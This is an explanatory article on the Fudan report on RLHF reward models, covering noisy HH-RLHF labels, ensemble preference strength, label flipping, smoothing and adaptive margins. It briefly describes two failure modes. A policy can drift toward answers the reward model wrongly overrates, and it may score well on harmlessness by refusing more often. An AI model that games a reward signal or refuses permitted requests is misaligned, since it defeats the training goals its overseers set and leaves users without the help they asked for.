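# Fudan's "Secrets of RLHF" Part II: noisy preference labels and reward model generalization

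## Reward models and the two problems the report addressed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Because people can't grade every answer the model writes during training, they compare a limited number of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

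Wang, Zheng and colleagues, a group led from Fudan University in Shanghai, published *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* in January 2024. The technical report addresses two problems with reward models. Many of the human comparisons used to train them are wrong or close to arbitrary, and the models often score text badly when it differs from the text they trained on. The group corrected or softened doubtful labels to address the first problem and tried contrastive learning and meta-learning for the second.

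### Three stages of training

RLHF usually starts from a pretrained language model, which can continue text but has no particular tendency to be a good assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to sample prompts, about 13,000 in OpenAI's case, and the model is trained to imitate them. The result is the SFT model.

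The second stage produces the reward model. The SFT model answers the same prompt at least twice, and a person marks the better answer. OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. To build the reward model, developers copy the SFT model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number for the whole response.

Reinforcement learning is the third stage, and the usual algorithm for it is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The language model, now called the policy, receives a prompt and writes an answer. The reward model scores the answer, and PPO adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Most implementations subtract a penalty from the score:

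total reward = r(x, y) − η · KL(policy ‖ SFT model)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the SFT model's, and η sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty keeps the answers varied and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are reliable.

No person reads the answers during PPO training. PPO reinforces an answer with a mistaken high score just as it does one that deserves its score, so the policy drifts towards whatever the reward model overrates. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* that the reward model's quality sets the upper limit on the policy's quality.

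### From comparisons to scores

A person supplies only a choice between two answers, and the reward model has to output a number. The link between them is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write r_c for the score of the chosen response and r_r for the score of the rejected one. The probability that a person prefers the chosen response is then

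p = exp(r_c) / (exp(r_c) + exp(r_r)) = σ(r_c − r_r),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. (The report's own version has a misprint, with the rejected response's term twice in the denominator.) Training minimizes the loss

−log σ(r_c − r_r),

averaged over all the preference pairs.

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 2.0 and the other 1.0, and the annotator chose the first. The gap is 1, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the gap would be −1, the probability about 0.27 and the loss about 1.31.

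The size of the training signal matters more here than the loss itself. For each pair, the strength of that signal is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the labeled preference. In this example, it is 0.27 when the label agrees with the scores and 0.73 when it contradicts them. With a gap of 4 between the scores, it is about 0.02 or 0.98, so a wrong label on a pair the model scores with confidence shifts the scores about fifty times as strongly as the right label would. A modest share of wrong labels can therefore do a lot of damage.

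Two more properties of the formula come up repeatedly in this research. First, it depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and raw scores from two different reward models are not comparable. Second, the loss ignores how much better the preferred answer is, because a slightly better answer and an enormously better one get the same label.

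### Annotators disagree

The main dataset in the report is HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of about 170,000 preference pairs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was collected. Crowd workers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and chose the more harmful response, so the response they rejected counts as preferred when the goal is a harmless assistant.

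Anthropic spot-checked workers' writing, on the theory that people who hold interesting conversations judge answers better, but did not screen workers for agreement with anyone else's choices. Workers applied their own sense of "helpful" and "harmful". When Anthropic's researchers later compared their own choices with the workers', the two agreed about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor. They also noticed that workers often preferred responses with broken web links.

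Random choices would produce 50% agreement. To estimate the error rate roughly, assume that every pair has a right answer and that two annotators each miss it independently with probability e. They then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 63% agreement implies an error rate of about 25% each. If the researchers were always right, the workers' error rate would be 37%. OpenAI's training labelers for InstructGPT agreed with one another more often, 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 16% under the same assumptions as the first estimate.

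Wang and colleagues cite both numbers as evidence of noise, but Ouyang and colleagues had called their 72.6% "quite high" given the difficulty of the task. Both readings seem fair, since the rate is respectable for people making hard judgments but low for labels that the loss function treats as certain.

Some of the noise in preference labels probably comes from pairs with no clear winner, rather than from carelessness. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's earlier work on summarizing Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest. The researchers had designed the task themselves, so their disagreement on about a quarter of the pairs suggests that many were too close to call. Reversing a wrong label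 corrects it, but achieves nothing if neither response is clearly better.

Anthropic's interface let workers record how strongly they preferred a response. Bai and colleagues used this only to drop the pairs with the weakest preferences, and gave all the others equal weight. Wang and colleagues had to estimate preference strength afterwards from the scores of an ensemble of reward models.

### The policy's text changes

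A reward model typically trains on human comparisons of answers from the SFT model or a similar model. PPO then changes how the policy writes over thousands of steps. The better PPO works, the less the policy's answers resemble the ones people compared.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had already measured the consequence. They split their data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and ran reinforcement learning against one model while using the other only to score the policy. The two models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training scored the policy higher than the independent one did, so part of the apparent progress was an artifact of that particular reward model.

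In *MetaRM* (2024), which grew out of the second half of the Fudan report, Dou, Liu and colleagues looked at a different symptom. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled two answers from the policy and recorded the difference between the reward model's scores. The differences shrank as PPO went on, and the researchers concluded that the reward model loses its ability to tell answers apart. This is suggestive, but PPO can also make a policy's answers more alike, and nearly identical answers should get nearly identical scores.

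The same weakness shows up when the prompts change but the policy does not, for instance when developers use a reward model on a new kind of question. The straightforward fix is to collect fresh comparisons on the new text, as Anthropic did roughly weekly for about five weeks. That takes time and money, and the Fudan group wanted a method that needed no new labels.

### The report, its releases and its later versions

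The report has 27 authors, from two Fudan laboratories and the surveillance-camera company Hikvision. Part I, released in July 2023, was joint work with ByteDance and covered the PPO stage. Zheng and colleagues found that constraints on the policy, such as the KL penalty, mattered most for stable training, and they combined the settings that worked into a variant called PPO-max. Part I won a best paper award at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop. Part II looks for the source of instability one step earlier, in the reward model, and several of its experiments omit the KL penalty to make differences between reward models visible.

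According to the project's code repository, *MOSS-RLHF* (2023), the report came out on 12 January 2024, and the reward-model training code and an annotated copy of HH-RLHF followed three days later. The *Dataset Card for hh-rlhf-strength-cleaned* lists a preference strength for every pair and GPT-4 labels for the validation pairs. The group pooled Anthropic's data and re-split it into 151,000 training and 17,000 validation pairs, so accuracy on this validation set is not directly comparable with results on Anthropic's original test split.

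Two separate papers followed the report. *MetaRM* came out in May 2024, and a revised version appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in April 2025 as *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), including a co-author from the Chinese AI company Baichuan, published the work on noisy labels as *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* in the Findings of EMNLP in November 2024. Neither paper included the contrastive learning experiments.

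### The shared experimental setup

All the experiments use the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight language model. For dialogue, the team fine-tuned it on 96,000 chatbot conversations that users had shared, and trained the reward models on HH-RLHF with 10% held out for validation. For summarization, they used 123,169 Reddit posts with human-written summaries, plus OpenAI's comparisons between pairs of generated summaries. *MetaRM*, by Dou and colleagues, gives the same win rates as the report but describes a different fine-tuning set of 52,000 conversations and two passes over it instead of one, so the exact training setup behind those win rates is uncertain.

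"Secrets of RLHF" Part II compares two finished policies by having both answer 100 randomly drawn prompts and asking a judge for a win, a tie or a loss. The helpfulness prompts came from held-out HH-RLHF data, and the harmlessness prompts came from Anthropic's records of people trying to provoke its models. GPT-4 was the main judge and saw the two answers in random order. Human evaluators judged part of the results without knowing which policy had written which answer.

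GPT-4 agreed with the human evaluators 91% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 93% of the time. These rates are much higher than the 63% and 72.6% above. Answers from two different policies may be easier to tell apart than two samples from the same one, as the OpenAI summarization figures suggest. But Wang and colleagues do not report how many comparisons they used or how they counted ties, so the 91% is weak support for relying on GPT-4.

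For judging summaries, the report's prompt has GPT-4 assess "potential harm", which is an odd criterion for choosing the better summary of a Reddit post. In the data-quality paper, Wang and colleagues replaced this prompt with one about whether a summary is accurate, clear and concise.

A hundred prompts is a small sample. If a policy's true win rate is p, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/100), which peaks at 5 percentage points when p is one half. A measured 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 60%. When two methods are each compared with the same opponent, the difference between their win rates is more uncertain, with a standard error of around 7 points if the two results are independent. A gap of 3 or 4 points between two of the proposed methods is almost no evidence that one is better, while a result like 69 wins to 3 losses is far outside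 sampling error. These figures account only for the choice of prompts. They leave out any systematic bias in the judge and the variation between PPO runs, which can be considerable.

Wang and colleagues concede that their evaluation is "incomplete and less rigorous", and list the single model size and the lack of new preference data as further limits. They also write that new methods were not their main aim, and that they wanted to show training curves that other groups leave out. In the data-quality paper, they add that no clean set of human preferences exists to test against, and that training an ensemble of reward models takes extra computation. Dou and colleagues note that their method has no automatic signal for when to stop, so someone has to check with GPT-4 or human judges whether another round still helps.

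## Measuring preference strength and finding doubtful labels

The Fudan group's method for finding doubtful labels needs no new human judgments. When a label conflicts with the labels on most similar pairs, those pairs tend to outweigh it in training, and the trained reward model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. The group used the size and direction of that score gap to estimate how far each label could be trusted.

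### Ten score gaps for every pair

Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same preference pairs and shuffled the training order for each. Model m gives pair i a score gap,

d_im = r_m(x_i, chosen) − r_m(x_i, rejected).

The ten gaps have a mean and a standard deviation:

μ_i = (1/10) Σ_m d_im

s_i = √[(1/10) Σ_m (d_im − μ_i)²]

The mean μ_i is the pair's preference strength. It is positive when the ten models, on average, score the response the annotator chose above the one the annotator rejected, and negative when they score it below. The logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula turns this strength into a probability, σ(μ_i), that the label is the one a person would give.

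The report illustrates the range with three pairs. The last column applies the logistic function to the published means.

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response | Mean | Standard deviation | Implied probability of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | "That's a tough one." | A paragraph of sensible study advice | −5.86 | 0.75 | 0.3% |
| Setting up an outdoor running routine | Asks what kind of running | Asks what kind of program | 0.0027 | 0.22 | 50.1% |
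| A singer's home address | Refuses, as illegal and unethical | Gives an address, with a warning that it may be out of date | 9.16 | 0.99 | 99.99% |

The first label looks like a plain mistake, and the two answers in the second pair are almost equally good. But the first and third examples are extreme. Nearly all pairs in HH-RLHF have a preference strength between about −4 and 6, and many are close to zero, where it is harder to tell whether the label is right.

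### A quarter of the labels fall below zero

About 25% of the HH-RLHF training pairs have a negative mean preference strength, compared with about 15% of the pairs in OpenAI's summarization data. In the data-quality paper, Wang and colleagues take the lower share as a sign that the summarization data is less noisy.

A pair gets a negative mean whenever the ensemble fails to reproduce its label, so 25% is the ensemble's error rate on its own training data. Some of those failures come from bad labels and some from bad reward models. These shares therefore shouldn't be treated as the percentage of wrong labels, even though 25% matches the rough error rate implied by Anthropic's agreement figures.

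The data-quality paper's accuracy curves suggest that the second kind is common. Single reward models match roughly 70% of the original validation labels. Even on the pairs where GPT-4 and the human annotator picked the same response, they match only about 80%. Averaging ten models should help somewhat, but only with mistakes that differ from one model to the next.

Wang and colleagues sorted the pairs by preference strength, divided them into twenty groups and averaged the standard deviation within each. The average is flat across the middle groups and rises at both ends. They conclude that the models agree less on strong preferences and on serious errors, and suggest that very strong preferences may contain simple patterns that lead models to learn fragile features.

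A simpler explanation may be that the models score on different scales. If one model's scores are more spread out than another's, the two will differ most on the pairs with the largest gaps. In the table, the standard deviation is 13% of the mean's size for the studying example and 11% for the home address, which is about what modest differences in scale would produce. The ten models clearly agree on direction in both cases, since each mean is more than seven standard deviations from zero, but they differ on the size of the gap. A small spread can matter more for a pair whose mean is near zero, because another set of ten models might give a mean with the opposite sign.

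### Comparing the labels with GPT-4's

To check whether low preference strength indicates bad labels, the researchers had GPT-4 label the validation pairs, which the ten reward models had not trained on. They sorted these pairs by strength, split them into groups of 500 and counted how often GPT-4 chose the same response as the original annotator.

The match rate was 0.164 in the lowest group, 0.544 in the group nearest zero and 0.956 in the highest. In the lowest group, GPT-4 agreed with the annotator on 82 pairs and disagreed on 418. Near zero, it agreed with the human labels only slightly more often than chance.

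This is good evidence that strength ranks pairs sensibly. GPT-4 did not learn from these comparisons, so its agreement with the ensemble can't come from both having fitted the same labels. It is much weaker evidence about where to set the cutoff for reversing labels. A group of 500 is only 3% of the validation set, and the bottom fifth is almost seven times as large. If the match rate climbs steadily from 0.164 to 0.544 as strength approaches zero, it averages around 0.35 over the negative pairs. Reversing all of them would then spoil about one label for every two it repaired, assuming GPT-4's judgments are right.

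GPT-4's judgments may also be unreliable here. Its 91% agreement with human evaluators was measured on the answers of finished policies, not on HH-RLHF pairs. Under the published evaluation prompt, GPT-4 gives one verdict covering both helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas Anthropic's workers judged one or the other depending on the task. If a worker on the harmlessness task preferred a curt, safe reply to a detailed but slightly risky one, GPT-4 could reasonably prefer the detailed reply overall without the worker having made a mistake.

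### Training on one tenth at a time

The group then tested what a reward model learns from each part of the data. They sorted the training pairs by preference strength, split them into ten equal parts of about 15,000 pairs and trained a new reward model on each part alone. They evaluated all ten models on the same validation set.

- **Bottom 20%:** models trained on either of these two tenths did worse than random guessing.
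- **20% to 40%:** accuracy was about 50%, so the models learned almost nothing useful.
- **Top 60%:** these models learned to predict the validation labels well, but the very top tenth did not give the best result.

For a model trained on the top tenth, training loss fell unusually fast while validation loss rose, a standard sign of overfitting. This may be because, as in the address example, a model can get many such pairs right by learning to reward refusals, and that rule doesn't help it choose between two harmless answers.

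In a related experiment, the researchers started from the weakest pairs and retrained on steadily larger portions of the dataset. They needed a large amount of good data to overcome the damage from the first portions. When they started from the strongest pairs instead and left out the suspected errors, validation accuracy did not decline during training.

The below-chance accuracy doesn't prove that the bottom fifth is "incorrect data", as Wang and colleagues call it, because the way the pairs were selected almost guarantees that result. The ensemble learned the dataset's dominant patterns, and the bottom fifth consists of the pairs whose labels go against them. A model trained only on those pairs learns the reverse patterns, so it scores below chance on a validation set that mostly follows the dominant ones.

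A dataset with no labeling mistakes could produce much the same results as HH-RLHF. Suppose three quarters of its annotators prefer thorough answers and one quarter prefer short ones. The ensemble would learn to favor thorough answers and give many of the minority's labels the lowest preference strengths. A model trained only on those labels would then score below chance.

Disagreement among the ten models can't expose this problem, because they share a base model, a training set and a loss function. Changing the order of the data shows how much the scores depend on that order, but it doesn't reveal a bias that all ten learned from the same pairs. Length may be one such bias. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found a weak correlation of 0.16 between response length and score in a different reward model trained on unaltered HH-RLHF labels. Some of that correlation may reflect a real preference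 for fuller answers, but a model that favors longer responses will also assign low strength to a correct label when the better response is the shorter one.

Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data creates the same risk. The two tasks can reward opposite behavior on similar prompts, so a single score has to be a compromise. A label that is right for one task can then get a negative strength because training on the other task's pairs shifts the score in the opposite direction.

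### A second estimate, from single responses

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later reported a higher estimate of the noise. It used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. Cleanlab flagged 125,334 of 321,600 HH-RLHF samples, or 38.97%.

The 39% is evidently a share of individual responses, not of comparisons, because the sample count is exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's release. A "chosen" response was only judged better than one alternative, so it may be a mediocre answer paired with a terrible one, just as a rejected response may be a good answer paired with an excellent one. Any method that judges responses separately will therefore contradict many labels that were sensible as comparisons, so the figure doesn't mean that 39% of the comparisons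 are wrong.

The results for other datasets fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 47.77% of a collection built from pairs of Reddit responses, but only 3.58% of HelpSteer, 6.09% of UltraFeedback and 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF. For the last three, Pan and colleagues could use ratings attached to individual responses. HH-RLHF may well be noisier than those three, but the difference in format probably explains much of the gap.

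Pan and colleagues used these estimates to set up SelectiveRM, their method for training on noisy labels. It converts each prompt and response into a vector with a frozen language model. It then matches the observed labels to the reward model's predicted scores, measuring the mismatch by how different the texts are and how badly the label fits the score. The matching has to cover only a fixed share of the data, roughly 1 minus the estimated noise rate, so that training step leaves out the samples with the largest mismatch.

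When the researchers deliberately flipped 20% of labels, SelectiveRM cut the mean squared error on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.089 to 0.057. They left HH-RLHF out of these tests and used the three datasets with few flagged labels, so that they could treat the original labels as the truth. They acknowledge that the method assumes clean labels fit the surrounding data better than noisy ones. Preference strength depends on much the same assumption, so both methods can fail when annotators repeat the same mistake.

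### Why random flips do less damage

Experiments with random noise suggest that reward models can tolerate many wrong labels, even though a fifth of the data teaches a model to do worse than chance. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels at random in four preference datasets and trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They describe the datasets as extremely noise invariant, with little loss of performance until 30–40% of the labels are wrong.

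That description is too optimistic for HH-RLHF. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 92.7% of their peak accuracy. The base Llama 2 7B model, which the Fudan group also used, kept the least. If its peak was around 70%, as in the Fudan experiments, its accuracy would have fallen to about 55%, losing most of its advantage over guessing, which gives 50%. With the same peak, the other three models would still be at 62–65%.

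Wu ran a similar test on HH-RLHF with two smaller models. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered an 86-million-parameter model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and its accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% flipped. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank much sooner, halving at 16.3% flipped labels for this model and at 32.6% for a 2-billion-parameter one.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains why gaps shrink before accuracy falls. Let q be the probability that people prefer response A to response B, and suppose a share p of all labels flips at random. The observed preference for A becomes

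q′ = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = p + (1 − 2p)q.

As long as p is below one half, q′ stays on the same side of 50% as q, so a model with enough data still ranks the two responses correctly, but with less confidence. For example, a true gap of 2 corresponds to q = 0.88. With 30% of labels flipped, q′ is 0.65 and the gap drops to about 0.63. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it doesn't reflect this change. In practice, data are limited and the weaker signal is harder to learn, so accuracy eventually falls too.

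Shen and colleagues saw the same drift, with predicted probabilities moving towards 50% as noise increased. This made the models better calibrated, meaning that their probabilities came closer to how often they were right. On UltraFeedback, the calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped, because the original models had been overconfident and noise made them less so. Low calibration error therefore doesn't prove that the labels are clean. A model that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell which response is better. Probabilities for HH-RLHF moved towards 50% faster than for most of the other datasets, which Shen and colleagues take as a hint that its labels were noisier to begin with.

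The same formula accounts for the Fudan result. Flips spread evenly over a dataset leave the correct labels in the majority for every kind of pair. In the lowest-strength group, however, GPT-4 rejected 84% of the labels. If its choices are treated as correct, p is 0.84, well past the point where the learned ranking reverses. Selecting low-strength pairs concentrates the contradictory labels, so a model trained only on those pairs sees too few correct labels to offset them. The complete dataset dilutes them, but errors tied to a recognizable feature can still be the majority among pairs with that feature. For example, if workers reliably preferred answers with web links, broken or not, more data of the same kind would reinforce the mistake.

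One of Wu's results is harder to reconcile with the Fudan experiments. When Wu flipped 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs with the largest score gaps left the training signal largely intact, while choosing those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. Wu describes the small-gap pairs as ambiguous, but in the Fudan experiments a model learned almost nothing from ambiguous pairs, so flipping them should have had little effect. And if "smallest" includes strongly negative gaps, Wu was flipping labels that the Fudan group thought needed flipping. Differences in the models and training setups may explain part of the discrepancy. For now, the claim that ambiguous pairs contribute nothing looks less secure than the tenths experiment alone suggests.

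### Mistakes, weak preferences and real disagreement

All these methods treat a label that goes against the pattern as a probable error, which some researchers dispute. Wu cites *Diverging Preferences* (M. J. Zhang et al., 2025) as finding that annotators' preferences diverge on more than 30% of examples, more because of systematic factors than random noise. If so, many "noisy" labels reflect a real difference in what people want from an answer.

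Wu's own experiment suggests a third possibility, that people often have no firm preference to record. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of HH-RLHF responses. On four trials, the next page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it and asked them to justify the choice. They did not report the switch 91% of the time, and some praised details that were only in the response they had rejected. Their choices matched the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time.

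There are reasons to be cautious about the 91% figure. Participants saw only one response on the justification page, and some may have noticed the switch without objecting. 40% showed some form of awareness during or after the task. Missing a switch also doesn't prove that someone would choose differently if asked again. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that every label reflects a settled opinion.

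These explanations call for different remedies. Reversing the label makes sense after a misclick. For a weak preference, a probability near 50% is a better target than a label that picks either response. If 70% of people firmly want one response and 30% the other, a single score can at best reflect the majority, and reversing the minority's labels removes the evidence that they disagree.

Asking the same people again would help to separate weak preferences, where one person's answer keeps changing, from disagreements, where two people consistently give opposite answers. HH-RLHF has only one label per comparison, so a strength of −2 could come from a careless click or from a worker who preferred the shorter answer.

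## Correcting labels and adding margins

Wang and colleagues at Fudan kept pairs with preference strengths like −2 and changed either their labels or the loss function. They had first tried standard methods for learning from noisy labels, but those methods typically assume every label is equally likely to be wrong, which made them a poor fit for preference data.

The methods are easiest to compare by how strongly each pushes the new model's scores towards the human label. Let d = r_c − r_r, where r_c and r_r are the new model's scores for the responses the annotator chose and rejected. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss pushes d upwards with strength 1 − σ(d), which is 0.5 when the two scores are equal. A negative push moves the scores in favour of the rejected response.

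### Flipping and smoothing labels

Label flipping swaps "chosen" and "rejected" in the pairs with the lowest preference strength. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each of the two weakest tenths of HH-RLHF alone, and validation accuracy was below chance. Flipping the labels raised it to roughly the level reached with normal data, which they took to confirm that the dataset contains noise.

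The result was almost guaranteed, though, because swapping every label in a training set has the same effect as reversing the sign of every score. A model that got 40% of the validation pairs right with the original labels should get about 60% right with the flipped ones. The improvement is therefore no stronger evidence of mistaken labels than the below-chance accuracy was.

Label smoothing replaces the certain label with a probability. The loss becomes

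−[(1 − α) log p + α log(1 − p)],

where p = σ(d) is the probability the model gives the human label and α is a number between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary loss, and setting it to 1 flips the label. In between, the loss is lowest when p equals 1 − α. For α = 0.05 that happens at a score gap of about 2.9, and any larger gap raises the loss. The ordinary loss has no such stopping point, because a model can always lower it a little by widening the gap.

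Some of the published settings make no sense under this formula. In the data-quality paper, Wang and colleagues set α to 0.8 for the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences, which would train the model to give the rejected response an 80% chance of being the better one. They presumably meant a probability of 0.8 for the human label. If so, the values they used for the weakest tenth, 0.05 and 0.2, would give the human label a probability of only 5% or 20%, which is close to flipping it. That may be why smoothing and flipping had such similar effects when the group applied them to the weakest tenth within the full dataset. With either method, accuracy rose faster than the baseline's and then stayed stable.

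### The adaptive margin

The idea of a margin came from Meta's Llama 2, whose annotators also rated how much better the preferred response was. According to Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), Meta subtracted a fixed number for each rating from the score gap inside the loss. One version used 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A strongly preferred response therefore had to score well above the other response before the loss became small.

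Wang and colleagues had no such ratings for HH-RLHF, so they used the ensemble's preference strength μ as the margin. Both of their papers print the loss as

−[log σ(r_c − r_r) − μ].

This can't be what they ran. The ensemble fixes μ before training starts, so here it only adds a constant to the loss. It has no gradient, and the model would train exactly as it does without a margin. The intended formula is evidently

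−log σ(r_c − r_r − μ),

which matches Llama 2's. It also fits the authors' explanation that larger margins lead to larger score differences, and their curves, in which the margin changes how the model trains. The training library Swift puts the margin in the same place, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a Llama 2-style margin as an option for any dataset with a margin column.

With the corrected formula, the push towards the human label is σ(μ − d), which equals σ(μ) when the two responses score the same. For the three example pairs in the previous section, σ(μ) is about 0.003 for the mislabeled studying question, 0.50 for the running routine and 0.9999 for the singer's address.

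A margin therefore weakens the effect of a wrong label but never reverses it. The weakening also fades. If the new model learns from other pairs that study advice is better than "That's a tough one", and its gap on this pair reaches the ensemble's −5.86, the push from the wrong label rises back to 0.50. This fits the group's finding that accuracy can still fall late in training when the margin is the only change.

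The report says that adding a margin "almost always" helps in these experiments, while the data-quality paper says it always does. The gain was small on the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences, where the scores were already far apart. On the pairs ranked between 30% and 40% by preference strength, the margin helped slightly and smoothing made almost no difference.

### LSAM

The report also tried a combination, with smoothing for pairs of negative strength and a margin for all pairs. In the data-quality paper, a single formula called label smoothing using adaptive margin (LSAM) takes its place:

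−[σ(μ) log p + (1 − σ(μ)) log(1 − p)].

Each pair gets its own soft label, σ(μ), which is the probability the ensemble assigns to the human label. The paper also calls this α, although α in its earlier smoothing formula is the weight on the opposite label. Putting σ(μ) into that formula, as the text suggests, would train a model to prefer the response the ensemble scores lower.

The push towards the human label is now σ(μ) − σ(d), which is zero when d equals μ. The table compares the methods on the example pairs. Its last column shows the studying question again, after the new model's gap has reached the ensemble's.

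| Method | Studying, equal scores | Running, equal scores | Address, equal scores | Studying, gap of −5.86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.997 |
| Flipping negative pairs | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.003 |
| Adaptive margin | 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.9999 | 0.50 |
| LSAM | −0.497 | 0.0007 | 0.4999 | 0 |

LSAM reverses the wrong label, almost ignores the running pair, and stops adjusting the new model once it reproduces the ensemble's average gap. This amounts to distillation, the standard technique of training one model to copy the predictions of one or more other models.

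The formula no longer depends on the human label. If someone swapped "chosen" and "rejected" after the ensemble had scored a pair, μ would change sign and the loss would stay the same. Annotators influence the new model only through the ensemble, so it inherits any bias that all ten models share. The published comparisons don't include the ensemble's own average score as a reward, or a model that copies just one of the ten, so it is hard to say how much of LSAM's benefit comes from better labels and how much from averaging.

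### Accuracy on three validation sets

The group measured reward model accuracy on the original validation labels, on GPT-4's labels for the same pairs, and on the subset where the two agree. On all three, the baseline improved until about step 4,500 and then clearly declined. The margin-only model followed a similar pattern but declined less. The models trained with flipping, flipping plus a margin, or LSAM stayed stable.

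With about 151,000 training pairs and 32 pairs per step, one pass through the data takes around 4,700 steps. The baseline's decline therefore began at about the point where the pairs started to repeat, which suggests that it was memorizing individual labels. Wang and colleagues trained for two or three passes to show this, but took the reward models for PPO from the end of the first pass. Training for only one pass would avoid most of the decline without correcting any labels.

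The baseline peaked higher than the denoising methods on the original labels. The authors attribute this to fitting noise, since the advantage disappeared on the other two sets. But a model can't predict random mistakes in pairs it has never seen. If the baseline matches held-out human labels better but GPT-4's labels no better, it must have learned a pattern in the annotators' choices that GPT-4 doesn't share. That pattern could be a bad habit, such as favoring answers with links, or a genuine human preference.

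### Results after PPO

The group ran PPO without a KL penalty. The policy's divergence from the SFT model grew steadily with the three denoising reward models, but with the baseline and margin-only models it rose sharply late in training and fluctuated widely. Perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability, also stayed fairly steady with the denoising models and fluctuated with the others. Large margins don't seem to cause the instability, because training was also stable with the reward model that combined label flipping with a margin.

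GPT-4 then compared each finished policy with one trained by ordinary RLHF. The figures are wins, ties and losses on 100 prompts.

| Test | Margin | Flipping | Flipping + margin | LSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 22/72/6 | 66/24/10 | 59/35/6 | 69/24/7 |
| Helpfulness | 21/58/21 | 20/60/20 | 28/56/16 | 24/60/16 |
| Reddit summaries | 65/10/25 | 53/5/42 | 67/8/25 | 64/8/28 |
| News summaries | 49/15/36 | 53/12/35 | 52/14/34 | 61/5/34 |

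The harmlessness results are strong for the three denoising methods, which each won at least 59 comparisons and lost at most 10, while the margin alone mostly produced ties. There is little evidence of improvement on helpfulness. Flipping and the margin each won as often as they lost. LSAM won 24 comparisons and lost 16, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that their methods consistently outperform ordinary RLHF.

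They suggest that the harmlessness labels may be especially noisy, and that helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict. Another possible explanation, less favorable to the method, is that the policy learned to refuse more often. Refusal is a dominant pattern in the harmlessness data, so pairs where the annotator preferred an answer to a refusal would tend to get low strength. Flipping those pairs would make the reward model favor refusals more uniformly, and a policy that refuses more will do well on prompts written to provoke harmful answers. A test on harmless requests that sound dangerous would help distinguish these explanations.

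The pattern reverses for summaries of Reddit posts, where the margin alone won 65 to 25 and flipping alone won 53 to 42. This may be because the dataset has fewer wrong labels to correct, as its smaller share of negative strengths suggests. LSAM had the best result when the policies summarized CNN and Daily Mail articles, a kind of text outside their training data.

The data-quality paper adds two public benchmarks of open-ended questions. On MT-bench, the average score rose from 5.82 with ordinary RLHF to 6.32 with LSAM. On Arena-Hard, where ordinary RLHF is fixed at 50, LSAM reached 55.3. But LSAM's answers were longer, averaging 386 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 338, and language models that act as judges tend to favor longer answers. Plain flipping reached 55.2 on Arena-Hard with 364 tokens, and it won 58.4% of direct comparisons on MT-bench, against 56.3% for LSAM. These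 results give little reason to choose LSAM, the more elaborate method, over plain flipping.

Both methods need the ten extra 7-billion-parameter reward models to identify suspect labels. Anyone using HH-RLHF can avoid training them, since the *Dataset Card for hh-rlhf-strength-cleaned* lists all ten models' scores for each response. A new dataset would require training all ten.

### Filtering by the size of the gap

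Meta itself dropped the margin for Llama 3 in 2024 because it helped less as the preference data grew. Other researchers have looked for ways to use the same information with fewer resources.

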